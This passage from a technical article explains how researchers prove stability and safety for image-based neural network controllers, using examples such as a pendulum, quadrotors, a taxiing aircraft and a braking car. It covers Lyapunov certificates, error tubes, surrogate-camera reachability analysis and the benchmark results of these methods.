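If |x| is at most 2, the next |x| is at most 1.15, so the state never leaves the range in which the error bound holds. We can therefore apply the inequality again and again. The two sides balance at |x| = 0.03/0.44, or about 0.068, and

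|x(t)| ≤ 0.56^t·|x(0)| + 0.068

The state converges to the interval from −0.068 to 0.068 from every starting point with |x| ≤ 2. If it starts at x = 2, it is within 0.075 of the target after ten steps.

The proof uses only the size of the error e, so it holds even if the error jumps whenever a pixel changes. It therefore works for digital cameras, which violate the smoothness assumptions of other proofs. The state may keep cycling inside the small interval, as a rod does when the policy can't detect small movements.

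This interval is the smallest that can be guaranteed with this controller and error bound. If the network underestimates every positive x by the full 0.05 + 0.1·x, the state settles at exactly 0.03/0.44, or about 0.068. Raising the gain from 0.6 to 1.1, the best value for this bound, shrinks the interval only to ±0.062.

### How fast the error may grow

The proof depends on how quickly the error grows with distance from the target. If we replace the slope of 0.1 by s, each step multiplies |x| by at most 0.5 + 0.6·s before adding 0.03:

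| Slope s | Factor per step | Distance from the target in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| 0.82 | 0.992 | no proof |

At s = 0.82 the limit would be 3.75, but the error bound holds only up to 2. The proof for this range fails just above s = 0.808. At s = 0.83 the factor reaches 1, and the proof would fail even if the error bound held everywhere.

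The loop itself can also fail at that point. A network with s = 0.83 might output only a sixth of the true x. The controller would then push back by 0.1·x, which cancels the machine's 10 per cent growth, so x would not shrink. This limit matches Dean and colleagues' condition that S·G must be below 1. A constant error of size E can push this machine off target by at most 0.6·E/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2·E, so G is 1.2 and the slope S must be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

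### Input-to-state stability

Control theorists call the general property behind this example input-to-state stability. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes it as a common way to express stability under disturbances. A loop with disturbance w has this property if, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |w|)

The function γ is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The function β has the same properties in its first argument and falls to zero as t grows. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, leaving a bound that depends only on the size of the disturbance. With perfect perception, the γ term is zero and the loop converges to its equilibrium. In the example, the disturbance is the error e, with β(r, t) = 0.5^t·r and γ(w) = 1.2·w.

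We can apply the inequality starting at any time, so it also covers a temporary failure. Suppose the machine has settled and glare ruins a single image. If the estimate is off by 3, the state moves to at most 1.83 and then converges again. If it is off by 4, the state may reach 2.43, where we have no bound on the next error.

Perception error bounds usually hold only near the training data, so the stability they give is local. *Perception-Based Sampled-Data Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (Cothren, Bianchin and colleagues, 2022) proves local input-to-state stability for a controller that uses a neural network's state estimates. The proof accounts for the machine moving under the last command between images. It also covers a moving target, where the remaining distance to the target depends on both how fast the target changes and the network's error.

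### Keypoints and a controller with one number of memory

Chou and Tedrake carry out this kind of proof for robots with several states and nonlinear dynamics. They avoid the camera map by having a network locate keypoints on the robot, because the true position of a keypoint has a simple formula. For a pendulum of length l, write s = sin θ and c = cos θ. The tip is at (−l·s, l·c), a polynomial in s and c. The equations of motion are also polynomials in s, c and the angular speed q, since s changes at the rate c·q and c at the rate −s·q. One more condition, s² + c² = 1, keeps s and c on the circle. The network's output is then

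y = h_k(x) + w

where h_k is the known polynomial and w is the network's error, with |w| ≤ w̄. The network itself need not be a polynomial, and the proof makes no other use of it.

The controller has two parts:

u = k(z, y)

ż = l(z, y)

Here k and l are low-degree polynomials and z is the controller's memory. In all the examples, z is a single number. This can be enough for a pendulum because z can follow the tip's position with a delay, and the difference between the two then indicates how fast the tip is moving. A conventional observer would estimate every state variable, which would double the number of variables in the proof.

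Chou and Tedrake look for a Lyapunov function V of the state and the memory together, with a sum-of-squares multiplier L that limits the proof to the region V ≤ ρ. Finding V for a given controller is manageable, but they want to find both. V̇ contains products of the coefficients of V and those of the controller, so the joint problem isn't convex. They therefore alternate:

1. Find a rough controller, for example by gradient descent on simulated runs, and a V that proves convergence from a small region around the target.
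2. Keep V fixed. Search for controller coefficients and a multiplier that prove convergence from a larger region V ≤ ρ.
3. Keep the controller and the multiplier fixed. Search for a new V whose region contains a larger ellipsoid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each step solves a sum-of-squares program or a short series of them. The ellipsoid never shrinks, although the process can get stuck before reaching the best controller. As an alternative, they train the controller's coefficients by gradient descent alone and look for a certificate afterwards. Certifying this controller is still much easier than certifying a neural network, because it is a short polynomial.

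To include the perception error, they treat w as an additional variable with its own multiplier L_w:

−V̇ + L·(V − ρ) + L_w·(|w|² − w̄²) must be a sum of squares

For every permitted error the last term is zero or negative, so V̇ can't be positive. (The paper prints w̄ in place of w̄². For bounds below 1 this admits larger errors, so the proof remains valid.) V can't fall everywhere, because at the target any error pushes the robot away. The proof therefore covers only the states between an outer and an inner level of V. Every trajectory that starts inside the outer level reaches the region inside the inner level and stays there.

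### How large the certified regions are

| System | Training images | Bound on keypoint error | Certified starts | Converges to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,000 | 0.003 | all states | V ≤ 0.00004 |
| Pole on a cart | 20,000 | 0.05 | V ≤ 2.75 | V ≤ 0.01 |
| Planar quadrotor | 40,000 | 0.003 | V ≤ 0.4 | V ≤ 0.0035 |
| 3D quadrotor | 150,000 | 0.003 | V ≤ 0.01 | V ≤ 0.003 |

The pendulum result is the strongest. The motor supplies at most 25 N·m of torque and gravity exerts up to 49 N·m, so the motor has to swing the rod back and forth to get it upright. The certificate still covers every starting angle and speed. The controller is a degree-two polynomial, and V has degree six.

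V has no units, but we can convert its values to distances for the two quadrotors. Their V is quadratic, so the width of a level set grows with the square root of its level. With perfect keypoints, Chou and Tedrake certified V ≤ 1.3 for the planar quadrotor and V ≤ 0.3 for the 3D one, and both regions contain states 15 metres from the target. If we scale down from 15 metres, the planar quadrotor with a camera converges to within about 0.8 metres of the target from up to roughly 8 metres away. The 3D quadrotor converges to within about 1.5 metres from up to about 2.7 metres away. Its inner set is more than half as wide as its certified region, so the proof shows little more than that the quadrotor stays in the area. It may settle much closer to the target in simulation.

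The error bounds are tight. If the pendulum's keypoint is measured in metres, as the 5-metre rod is, an error of 0.003 is 3 millimetres. The 64 by 64 pixel image has to show a circle 10 metres across, so each pixel covers about 16 centimetres, and the network would have to locate the tip to within a fiftieth of a pixel at every angle. Grey levels at the edge of the rod do carry information finer than a pixel. But Chou and Tedrake estimate such bounds from sampled errors, so they hold with high probability at best, and the certificate is a proof only if the bounds are true. In their simulations with real network outputs, all the sampled runs, including 150 of the pendulum, ended in the inner set.

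They compared their controllers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trained a neural network with memory, which received exact keypoints instead of images. On the pendulum, the network brought the rod close to upright from all 50 starts, but it output a slight torque at upright, so the rod never came to rest. On the cart, it kept the pole up while the cart rolled back and forth, ending an average of 6.1 from the goal. It failed to stabilise either quadrotor.

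This comparison shows that a linear controller that stores only one number can stabilise systems on which a much more complex policy failed. It doesn't rule out solving these tasks with reinforcement learning. Chou and Tedrake suspect that PPO's early actions destabilised the quadrotors so quickly that it had little to learn from, and that limiting the rewards or observations might have helped.

The two ways of finding a polynomial controller did better on different systems. Gradient descent found the controller that swings the pendulum up, while the alternating method found one that works only near upright. The alternating method is designed to enlarge an ellipsoid, which is a poor match for a spiral-shaped certified region like the pendulum's. On the cart, the alternating method certified a far larger region than gradient descent did.

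### Error tubes around a planned path

For a robot that follows a planned path to a goal among obstacles, we need a different kind of guarantee, a bound on how far the robot can stray from the path. Chou and colleagues derive this bound with contraction theory, which studies the distance between two trajectories instead of the distance to a fixed point. For example, if x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + r(t), where r is any signal, the distance between two trajectories with the same r halves at each step, even if neither trajectory settles. Similarly, a contracting controller brings the robot closer to its planned path wherever the path leads.

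The method uses a control contraction metric, a measure of distance that can vary from state to state, under which some available action always shrinks the distance to the plan at a rate of at least λ_c. A second metric does the same for an observer. The perception network extracts only the quantities visible in one image, such as position and heading, and the observer estimates the rest.

Let d_c be the distance between the robot and its plan, and d_e the distance between the estimate and the robot. With a perception error bound ε, they satisfy

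ḋ_c ≤ −λ_c·d_c + L·d_e + a

ḋ_e ≤ −λ_e·d_e + b + c·ε

The constants a and b account for disturbances and sensor noise, c converts the network's error into the observer's units, and L measures how much estimation error degrades the control. Solving the two inequalities forward in time gives a tube around the plan that the robot stays inside, and a tube around the robot that its estimated state stays inside. For the simulated car, λ_c is 2.5 and L is 3.28, so a lasting estimation error of 1 adds about 1.3 to the distance from the plan.

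If the perception error grows as the robot moves away from the plan, the second inequality gains a term m·d_c. The tubes then stay bounded over a long path only if L·m is smaller than λ_c·λ_e. This is the same kind of limit as the slope of 0.83 in the one-dimensional example.

Too large an estimate of L would make the tubes too wide to be useful. Many different actions bring the robot closer to the plan fast enough, so Chou and colleagues estimate L using the distance from the action taken to the nearest of these. This distance is zero when the action taken is itself good enough, and it is often much smaller than the distance to the action the controller would have chosen if it knew the true state.

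The planner builds a tree of possible paths by trying random actions. For each new branch it computes the tubes and rejects the branch if the robot could hit an obstacle. It also rejects branches on which the tubes leave the "trusted domain", where the network has training data and the controller and observer work. Chou and colleagues tested both precautions by planning without them. The table gives the number of simulated runs, out of 150, in which the robot left its computed tube:

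| System | Full method | Ignoring the trusted domain | Assuming perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0 | 61 | 142 |

Some of the runs in the last two columns ended in crashes. The images were 48 by 48 pixels, and the car's included depth as well as colour. The obstacles in the car's course changed position from run to run. Planning took an average of 2.5 minutes for the car and 6 minutes for the quadrotor.

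In a third task, a robot arm holding a rubber duck had to determine the duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians. It succeeded in all 100 trials when it followed the planned movements, but in only 7 when it stayed still. The planner moved the arm to positions where the network's error was smaller. When the planner ignored the trusted domain, the arm sometimes moved the duck out of the camera's view, and it succeeded in only 79 of 100 trials.

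The guarantee that the robot reaches its goal safely is probabilistic because Chou and colleagues estimate the constants it relies on, such as L and the error bound, from samples. They use extreme-value theory, whose stated probability is exact only with infinitely many samples. They also assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are and that the training images contain no noise. All 150 car runs succeeded. By the formula for clean runs, this gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of runs from the same distribution leave the tube.

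### Choosing a path on which the camera works well

The contraction method designs the controller first, then searches for a path that suits it. *VISION-SLS* optimises the path and the feedback together, so the robot can avoid places where its camera is unreliable. It works with images of 512 by 512 pixels.

The images pass through DINOv2, a large vision network already trained on general photographs. A small network then reduces DINOv2's output to a few numbers. Training makes these numbers match a linear function C·x of the state, where C is also learned. This objective alone has a useless solution, in which C is zero and the small network always outputs zero. The training therefore also rewards choices of C that make it possible to work out the whole state from the numbers over several steps.

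The remaining mismatch is the perception error. The method measures this error on a set of images and bounds it with a polynomial b(x) in the state x, fitted to lie above nearly all the measurements. For a car in a parking lot, the bound fitted to 50 images held at 91.4 per cent of 500 test states, and 1,500 images raised this to 99 per cent.

The next step is to choose the feedback, using a technique called system level synthesis. In the one-dimensional example, let the controller's gain be k instead of 0.6. A perception error of 1 then moves the state by −k at the next step, by −(1.1 − k)·k at the one after, and so on. A limit on the state after many steps is therefore a complicated function of k. System level synthesis treats the responses themselves, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, as the unknowns. Only linear equations connect them, and errors of up to 0.05 can move the state by at most

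0.05·(|Φ₁| + |Φ₂| + |Φ₃| + …)

This expression is convex, so a solver can efficiently keep it below a chosen limit and then recover the gains. For k = 0.6, the expression is 0.05·(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + …) = 0.06.

For a robot with several state variables, the response for each pair of times is a matrix, and the errors at each time have their own bound b(x). The method linearises the dynamics around a trial path, computes the feedback and the resulting tube, adjusts the path, and repeats this up to 20 times. The tube must satisfy every constraint, such as staying clear of obstacles, at every step. Because b(x) depends on the path, a detour can reduce the error. In one simple test, a point in the plane had to get from (0, 2) to a small square around (0, 0), with a perception error of 0.02·(p − 2)², where p is its horizontal position. The error is 0.08 on the direct route and zero at p = 2. The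 planned path went towards p = 2, which made the estimate more accurate, and then returned to the square.

For each system, the developers simulated 50 runs from each of 15 starting states. They compared the method with a planner that assumes perfect perception when it chooses the path, and with one that seeks good views but leaves no safety margin:

| System | Outcome | *VISION-SLS* | Assumes perfect perception | No margin |
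|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, four states | Reached the goal safely | 98.53% | 93.47% | 48.13% |
| Car, four states | Violated a constraint | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Quadrotor, ten states | Reached the goal safely | 100% | 100% | 29.47% |
| Quadrotor, ten states | Violated a constraint | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |

The car had to cross a parking lot in 4.5 seconds, guided by an overhead camera whose view was almost completely blocked in the middle. The chosen path went around the blocked area. The quadrotor used its own camera, and in its task the planner that assumes perfect perception did equally well, though with wider tubes. That experiment therefore shows the value of safety margins more than the value of choosing the path and feedback together. Planning took 3.6 seconds for the car and 5.6 seconds for the quadrotor.

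The car violated a constraint in 12 of its 750 runs, even though the theorem rules out violations. The theorem assumes that b(x) covers every error, but it failed to cover about 1 per cent of the errors on the test states. In these experiments, *VISION-SLS* also omits the theorem's term for the error from linearising the dynamics. Either the uncovered errors or the missing term could explain the violations.

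In a hardware test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, crossed an office and avoided the furniture using its onboard camera. The developers trained its perception on 1,096 images taken in varying light. A constant error bound of 0.05 covered 99.8 per cent of the errors along the route. The robot stayed inside the computed tube in all three runs. Three successful runs alone establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below 63 per cent, so most of the support for the method comes from the theorem and the simulations.

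The largest test was a backflip by a humanoid robot with 59 states. The controller received the joint angles and the body's position and orientation instead of camera images, and had no direct measurements of speed. The model covered only the 0.6 seconds in which the robot was off the ground, and the computation took 3.2 hours. The test shows that the optimisation can handle many states, but it provides no evidence about control from images at that scale.

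*VISION-SLS* guarantees that constraints hold for a fixed number of steps, provided the empirically calibrated bounds are correct, but it doesn't prove convergence. An engineer could get convergence by ending the path inside the certified region of another controller, such as one of Chou and Tedrake's, and switching to that controller there.

### Policies that nobody designed for a proof

These methods work on controllers designed for certification. An engineer who has already trained an end-to-end policy can't apply them directly, because the policy produces no state estimate to compare with the true state. If the engineer replaced the policy with a keypoint detector and a polynomial, the proof would cover only the replacement.

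If the existing system does have a separate perception network, its controller can stay as it is. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a method for checking whether any sequence of permitted perception errors can make a system with a given controller and estimator unsafe before a deadline. The controller does not have to be a polynomial.

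For an end-to-end policy, we can try to bound the error in the action instead of the error in the estimate. The proof in the one-dimensional example didn't depend on what the network estimated, so it also works for a policy that turns the image taken in state x into an action within 0.03 + 0.06·|x| of −0.6·x. The state obeys the same inequality and converges to the same interval. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) uses this type of argument for a transformer, a kind of large neural network, that controls linear systems from recent states. It treats the transformer as a known stable controller plus a bounded error, and finds a region that the system never leaves.

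With a camera, this requires bounding the difference between the two actions for every image the camera can produce, which is as hard as bounding the perception error. The approach also works only if the policy resembles a controller that we can already certify, so it can't prove stability for a policy that stabilises the machine with actions far from those of any simple controller.

Chou and Tedrake reply more directly, arguing that the complex policy may be unnecessary. Their argument is persuasive for balancing and hovering, where a few points on a rigid body give the controller everything it needs and engineers know the equations of motion. It is less persuasive for a robot that folds laundry, because no short list of keypoints describes a crumpled shirt and nobody has a simple polynomial model of how it moves. Even for rigid robots, the method needs thousands of images labelled with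 the true keypoints. Chou and Tedrake hope to learn suitable features and their dynamics from unlabelled images.

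## Replacing the camera with a learned image generator

To analyse an end-to-end policy as it is, we need a formula for the camera map. We can get an approximate one by training a neural network, called a surrogate camera, to generate the image that the camera would take in each state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with such a network and analysed the resulting closed loop in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

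### Joining the generator to the policy

The surrogate camera is a function g(x, z) that returns an image. The state x determines what the picture shows, such as the angle of the rod. The latent variables z, like the ten extra numbers in the generator of Ma and colleagues, account for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as the light. Since g outputs exactly what the policy K takes as input, we can stack the two networks:

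u(t) = K(g(x(t), z(t)))

This gives a single network with x and z as its inputs. For the pendulum, the inputs could be the two angles in the last two images and a number for the brightness, instead of 42,336 pixel values. The pixels are now a layer in the middle of the network, so the verifier no longer has to split them. It takes a box of states, calculates bounds on the images g can generate there, and passes those bounds to the policy. The bounds still include some images that g can't generate, but they get tighter as the box gets smaller.

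In a proof, z may take any value in its range at every step, so the light in the model can change from noon to dusk between two frames. This makes the analysis pessimistic, but the result also covers light that stays constant.

A generator built from the usual layers is continuous, so the model also omits the small jumps in a digital picture. This simplifies the proof but makes the model of the camera slightly inaccurate. If the model converges exactly to a point, we can expect the real machine to converge at best to a small set around it.

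### A taxiing aircraft with a camera on its wing

Katz and colleagues studied almost the same taxiing task as Chakraborty and Bansal, also at 5 metres per second and in the flight simulator X-Plane. Their state leaves out the position along the runway, so it consists only of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. The policy comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). It first shrinks the picture to 128 by 256 grey pixels, divides this into squares of 16 by 16, and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square. The result has only 8 by 16 pixels, but the white runway markings remain visible. A network with just 32 neurons turns these 128 numbers into estimates p̂ and θ̂, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

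p(t+1) = p(t) + v·Δt·sin θ(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ(t)

φ(t) = −0.74·p̂(t) − 0.44·θ̂(t)

Here v is the speed and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels. The last equation uses metres and degrees. If the estimates were perfect, small deviations would shrink to a few per cent of their initial size within 16 seconds.

To train the surrogate camera, they collected 10,000 pictures from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, at random distances of up to 11 metres from the centreline and heading errors of up to 30 degrees. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to make pictures that fool a second network, while the second learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator takes p, θ and two latent variables as input. The latent variables are meant to capture how the picture changes as the aircraft rolls forward past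 the centreline's dashes.

Most verifiers can't handle this first generator's architecture, so they trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. When they instead trained the simpler network directly against the GAN's second network, it produced only pictures taken between two dashes. They also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because pictures near the ends of the range often had visible defects.

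The proof divides the states into 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
2. The equations of motion turn these angles into a rectangle that contains every possible next state. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle is a possible successor.
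3. A cell is safe if no chain of successors leads from it off the runway, which ends 10 metres from the centreline.

The modelled aircraft stays on the runway from every start that isn't close to the edge and pointing outwards. Katz and colleagues also computed which cells it could reach over time from all cells with |p| ≤ 10 metres and |θ| ≤ 10 degrees. The set of reachable cells shrank and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The final set maps into itself, so the aircraft cannot leave it. This proves that the aircraft converges from these starts to a small set near the centreline, for every sequence of images the generator can produce.

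It doesn't prove that the aircraft stays on the runway on the way there. By the equations above, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres out, pointing 10 degrees outwards, crosses the edge by about 30 centimetres before turning back.

The joined network has since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which verifiers check whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of a linear function in each region of states.

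### Dividing the closed loop into linear pieces

Vincent and Schwager computed regions of attraction for the same task. They used a version of the surrogate camera without latent variables, so that each state has exactly one picture. They also trained a network to approximate the equations of motion at five steps per second, since the sine and tangent in those equations are not piecewise linear. The whole loop is then one ReLU network that takes the current state and returns the next.

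Each neuron of such a network is either on or off. Among states where the same neurons are on, the network is a linear function plus a constant, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + b. These states form a polygon, because each neuron adds a straight line that the state can't cross without switching that neuron. The algorithm starts with the polygon around any one state and solves small linear programs to find which of these lines form its edges. At each edge, it switches the neurons that change there to get the neighbouring polygon, and it continues until it has covered the whole area.

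For distances up to 5 metres and heading errors up to 15 degrees, it found 93,298 polygons in 44 hours. On average, they have about a twenty-fifth of the area of one of Katz's cells. The region of attraction then takes four steps:

1. In each polygon, solve x = A·x + b. If the solution lies inside the polygon, it is an equilibrium. It is stable if all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size.
2. Around each stable equilibrium, construct a small invariant set from which the loop converges. This is a standard calculation because the loop is exactly linear there. Shrink the set until it fits inside the polygon. This is the seed region.
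3. Find all states that enter the seed region in one step. In each polygon, these are the states for which A·x + b lies in the seed, and they again form a polygon.
4. Add these states to the region and repeat step 3 with the larger region.

A loop with one state variable shows how the region grows. Suppose the next state is 0.5·x when |x| ≤ 1, 2x − 1.5 when x is above 1, and 2x + 1.5 when x is below −1. Zero is a stable equilibrium, and 1.5 and −1.5 are unstable ones. The seed can be the interval from −1 to 1. One backward step extends the region to ±1.25, because 2 × 1.25 − 1.5 = 1, and the next two extend it to ±1.375 and ±1.4375. The distance to the true limit of 1.5 halves each time, so ten steps cover nearly the whole region.

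This method does not require a Lyapunov function, and a search for one could fail even if the loop is stable. Vincent and Schwager estimate that a known way of constructing one for piecewise linear systems would have needed a linear program with about 400,000 variables. The backward method also gives a valid region whenever it is stopped.

But the number of polygons grows with every step. To limit the work, Vincent and Schwager merged polygons where possible and used the fact that the aircraft's closed-loop map has a continuous inverse. The states that lead into a connected region are therefore connected themselves, so the algorithm only has to search next to states it has already found. In a smaller example, this reduced the number of polygons to examine from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one minute.

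The aircraft analysis used 51 backward steps, which correspond to about ten seconds of taxiing. The resulting regions consist of 13,805 polygons. States outside these regions may still converge, but take longer.

### Two lines that the aircraft may follow

The loop has two stable equilibria, each with its own region of attraction, and one unstable equilibrium. Under the equations of motion, the distance p stays constant only if θ is zero, and θ stays constant only if the steering angle is zero. So at each equilibrium the aircraft rolls parallel to the centreline, at a distance where the policy outputs a steering angle of zero.

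With perfect estimates, the steering angle is zero only at distance zero. Suppose the network's estimate has a dip near the centre, so that the steering angle passes through zero at three distances. At the outer two, the policy steers the aircraft back when it drifts in either direction. At the middle one, it steers the aircraft further away. This would produce the combination that Vincent and Schwager found.

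The aircraft therefore follows one of two parallel lines, depending on where it starts. No Lyapunov function can prove convergence to a single equilibrium over the whole area, and a search for one would fail without showing why. Whether two lines are a problem depends on how far they are from the centre. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required its taxiing network, TaxiNet, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Two stable lines 20 centimetres either side of the centre would be well within this limit. If one were 2 metres out, an aircraft starting anywhere in its region of attraction would eventually exceed the limit.

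The two lines may also be specific to the model. Near the centreline the steering angle is close to zero, so a small error in the generated pictures can create or remove an equilibrium. Without latent variables, the generated runway also looks the same along its whole length. On a real runway the dashes move past the aircraft, and the distance at which the policy stops steering would shift with them. An aircraft might then wander between the two lines. The invariant set of Katz and colleagues is a weaker result than convergence to a point, but it allows for this variation.

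### Why the computed sets grow too large

Exact division is practical only for small networks and few state variables. Other methods over-approximate the reachable set at each step and start the next step from the result, so any excess carries over. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two causes of excess in the cell method.

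One source of overestimation is that the method computes the range of actions first and discards which action belongs to which state. Take x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −0.5·x. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.5 and 0.5. But if we know only that u is between −0.5 and 0.5, we have to allow any next state from −1.5 to 1.5, so a loop that halves its error at each step appears to diverge.

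The other cause is rounding up to whole cells. It is easiest to understand in their second benchmark, a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its state is the distance d and the speed v. A network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel picture, and a second network chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1, 20 times a second:

d(t+1) = d(t) − v(t)·Δt

v(t+1) = v(t) − (2.53 + 5.40·u(t))·Δt

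The method divides the starting states, which are distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second, into 100 by 100 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car that is 59.5 metres away and rolling at 0.2 metres per second moves one centimetre in each 0.05-second step, which may take it into the next cell. The method then assumes that the car could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge, so another step may take it into the cell after that. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance 0.6 metres per step, or 12 metres per second. Rounding also lets it keep its speed, because without braking it loses only 0.13 metres per second per step, less than half a cell. As a result, the car appears to crash after a hundred steps.

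Cai and colleagues reduced the first kind of excess by composition, which means analysing the generator, the policy and the equations of motion together. They reduced the second by unrolling, which means joining two or three steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. For the taxiing aircraft, they counted the cells that each method considered reachable:

| Method | Reachable after two steps from one cell | In the final invariant set |
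|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for the actions | 55 | 661 |
| Composition | 40 | 383 |
| Composition and unrolling of two steps | 25 | 240 |

The last method took 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 for composition alone. But when the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

Composition can also fail outright. When Cai and colleagues added the taxiing equations to the network as an extra layer, the verifier's first rough bound on the steering angle exceeded 90 degrees, where its tangent is infinite. They had to switch to a slower method that tracks exactly how each output depends on the inputs.

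Analysing the braking car one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, and 3,868 remained unresolved. Using fewer pictures per second made the proof easier. With 10 pictures per second instead of 20, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but only 7.4 per cent of all cells remained unresolved. With 5 per second, 3.5 per cent remained unresolved. The car moves further between pictures at these lower rates, so the analysis covers the same time with fewer roundings.

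### Choosing which way to cut a cell

When a cell fails, the verifier can split it in two and try again, but it must choose which state variable to split. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first looked for what makes the verifier's reachable sets too large. Their world model, a network that predicts what a machine's sensors will show, generates one 96 by 96 pixel image per state and has no latent variables. They compared the verifier's reachable sets with sets computed from nearly exact action ranges. On average, the bounds on the generator and the policy caused 67 to 78 per cent of the excess in their four benchmarks, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The share from the generator and policy rose from 36–62 per cent for small boxes to 83–96 per cent for large ones.

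So a good cut narrows the range of pictures, and hence of actions. For each state variable, the method tentatively halves the cell along that variable, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the actions in the two runs. It then cuts the cell along the variable with the largest total.

Summing over a whole run matters because some variables don't appear in the picture. In the pole-on-a-cart benchmark, the cart's speed has no effect on the current picture and hardly any on whether the pole falls within 20 steps, but it determines where the cart will be in later pictures. A rule based only on the current action never cuts along the speed and left 86 per cent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. Cutting along all four variables at once left 22 per cent, and the action-guided rule left 8 per cent.

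In a braking benchmark with two unknown constants as extra state variables, the action-guided rule again performed best but left 56 per cent undecided. For the pendulum, it left 4 per cent undecided after 400 seconds, about the same as a simpler rule. None of these rules can make a proof wrong, since they only determine what the verifier examines next.

### Ten thousand braking starts

Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells of the original greyscale braking benchmark. They started with the methods that need less computation. They simulated 5,000 runs from each cell, and a confirmed crash settled the cell. For the remaining cells, they computed reachable sets forwards in time, tightened the bounds, and split cells that failed. They then tried unrolling several steps at once.

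Finally, it combines forward and backward analysis. The backward analysis starts from a crash and computes a set containing every state from which the car could still crash in the time left. If the forward set at some intermediate step doesn't overlap this backward set, the car is safe. Neither computation has to cover the full 11.9 seconds, so less excess accumulates. Backward analysis decided 3,774 cells, forward analysis with refinement 2,759, and unrolling three.

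| Surrogate camera and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, combined analysis | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, combined analysis | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

About 1,030 of the 1,043 hours went to the previously unresolved cells. The procedure proved the 2,669 easier cells again in under 10 hours.

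According to the equations of motion, the camera pictures can make a difference in only about 30 per cent of the starting states. From roughly 32 per cent, the car crashes whatever the policy does, since stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres even with full braking from the first step. From about 38 per cent, the car stops in time without braking because it slows by 2.53 metres per second every second anyway, so the pictures are unnecessary. In most of the 3,464 crash cells, therefore, no policy could prevent a crash. Unrolling proved 2,669 cells, fewer than the roughly 3,800 in which the car stops without braking.

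In effect, the greyscale result covers only slight variations of one picture at each distance. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent variables as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the benchmark restricts each to ±0.01. A variable with that distribution falls in this range less than 1 per cent of the time.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model whose single latent variable has a physical meaning, the height of the sun. It ranges from the horizon to directly overhead, so we can say which conditions the proof covers. They recorded 13,056 pictures in the CARLA simulator, each labelled with its distance and sun height, and trained the model on the pictures from 150 of the 240 simulated runs. The GAN for the colour version had 3.86 million adjustable numbers, too many for the verifier to analyse on their graphics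 processor, while the world model has 28,591. The procedure left 1,825 cells unresolved, including 1,822 that it had not yet tried. They estimate that a full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also had to simplify the car's perception network. The original has attention layers, which let each part of a picture influence how the network processes every other part. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and verifiers bound such products loosely. In 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells with a network without attention, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with one of the original size. But the largest network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38, so the networks easiest to verify may not be the ones an engineer would want to use.

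### What a stability proof would need in addition

The braking results are reach-avoid results. They show that the car's speed drops to zero before its distance does, and the analysis ends there. The requirement does not specify where the car should stop, so there is no single equilibrium for it to converge to.

The pendulum of Geng and colleagues has a natural equilibrium, but the proofs show only that the rod comes within 9 degrees of upright at some point in 20 steps. Proving convergence would also require a certified region of attraction that contains the whole goal set. The joined network is a function of the state, so the branch-and-bound tools for Lyapunov functions could in principle provide one. The latent variables would act as disturbances, and if they change the steering or the torque at the equilibrium, the state can converge only to a set whose size depends on their range.

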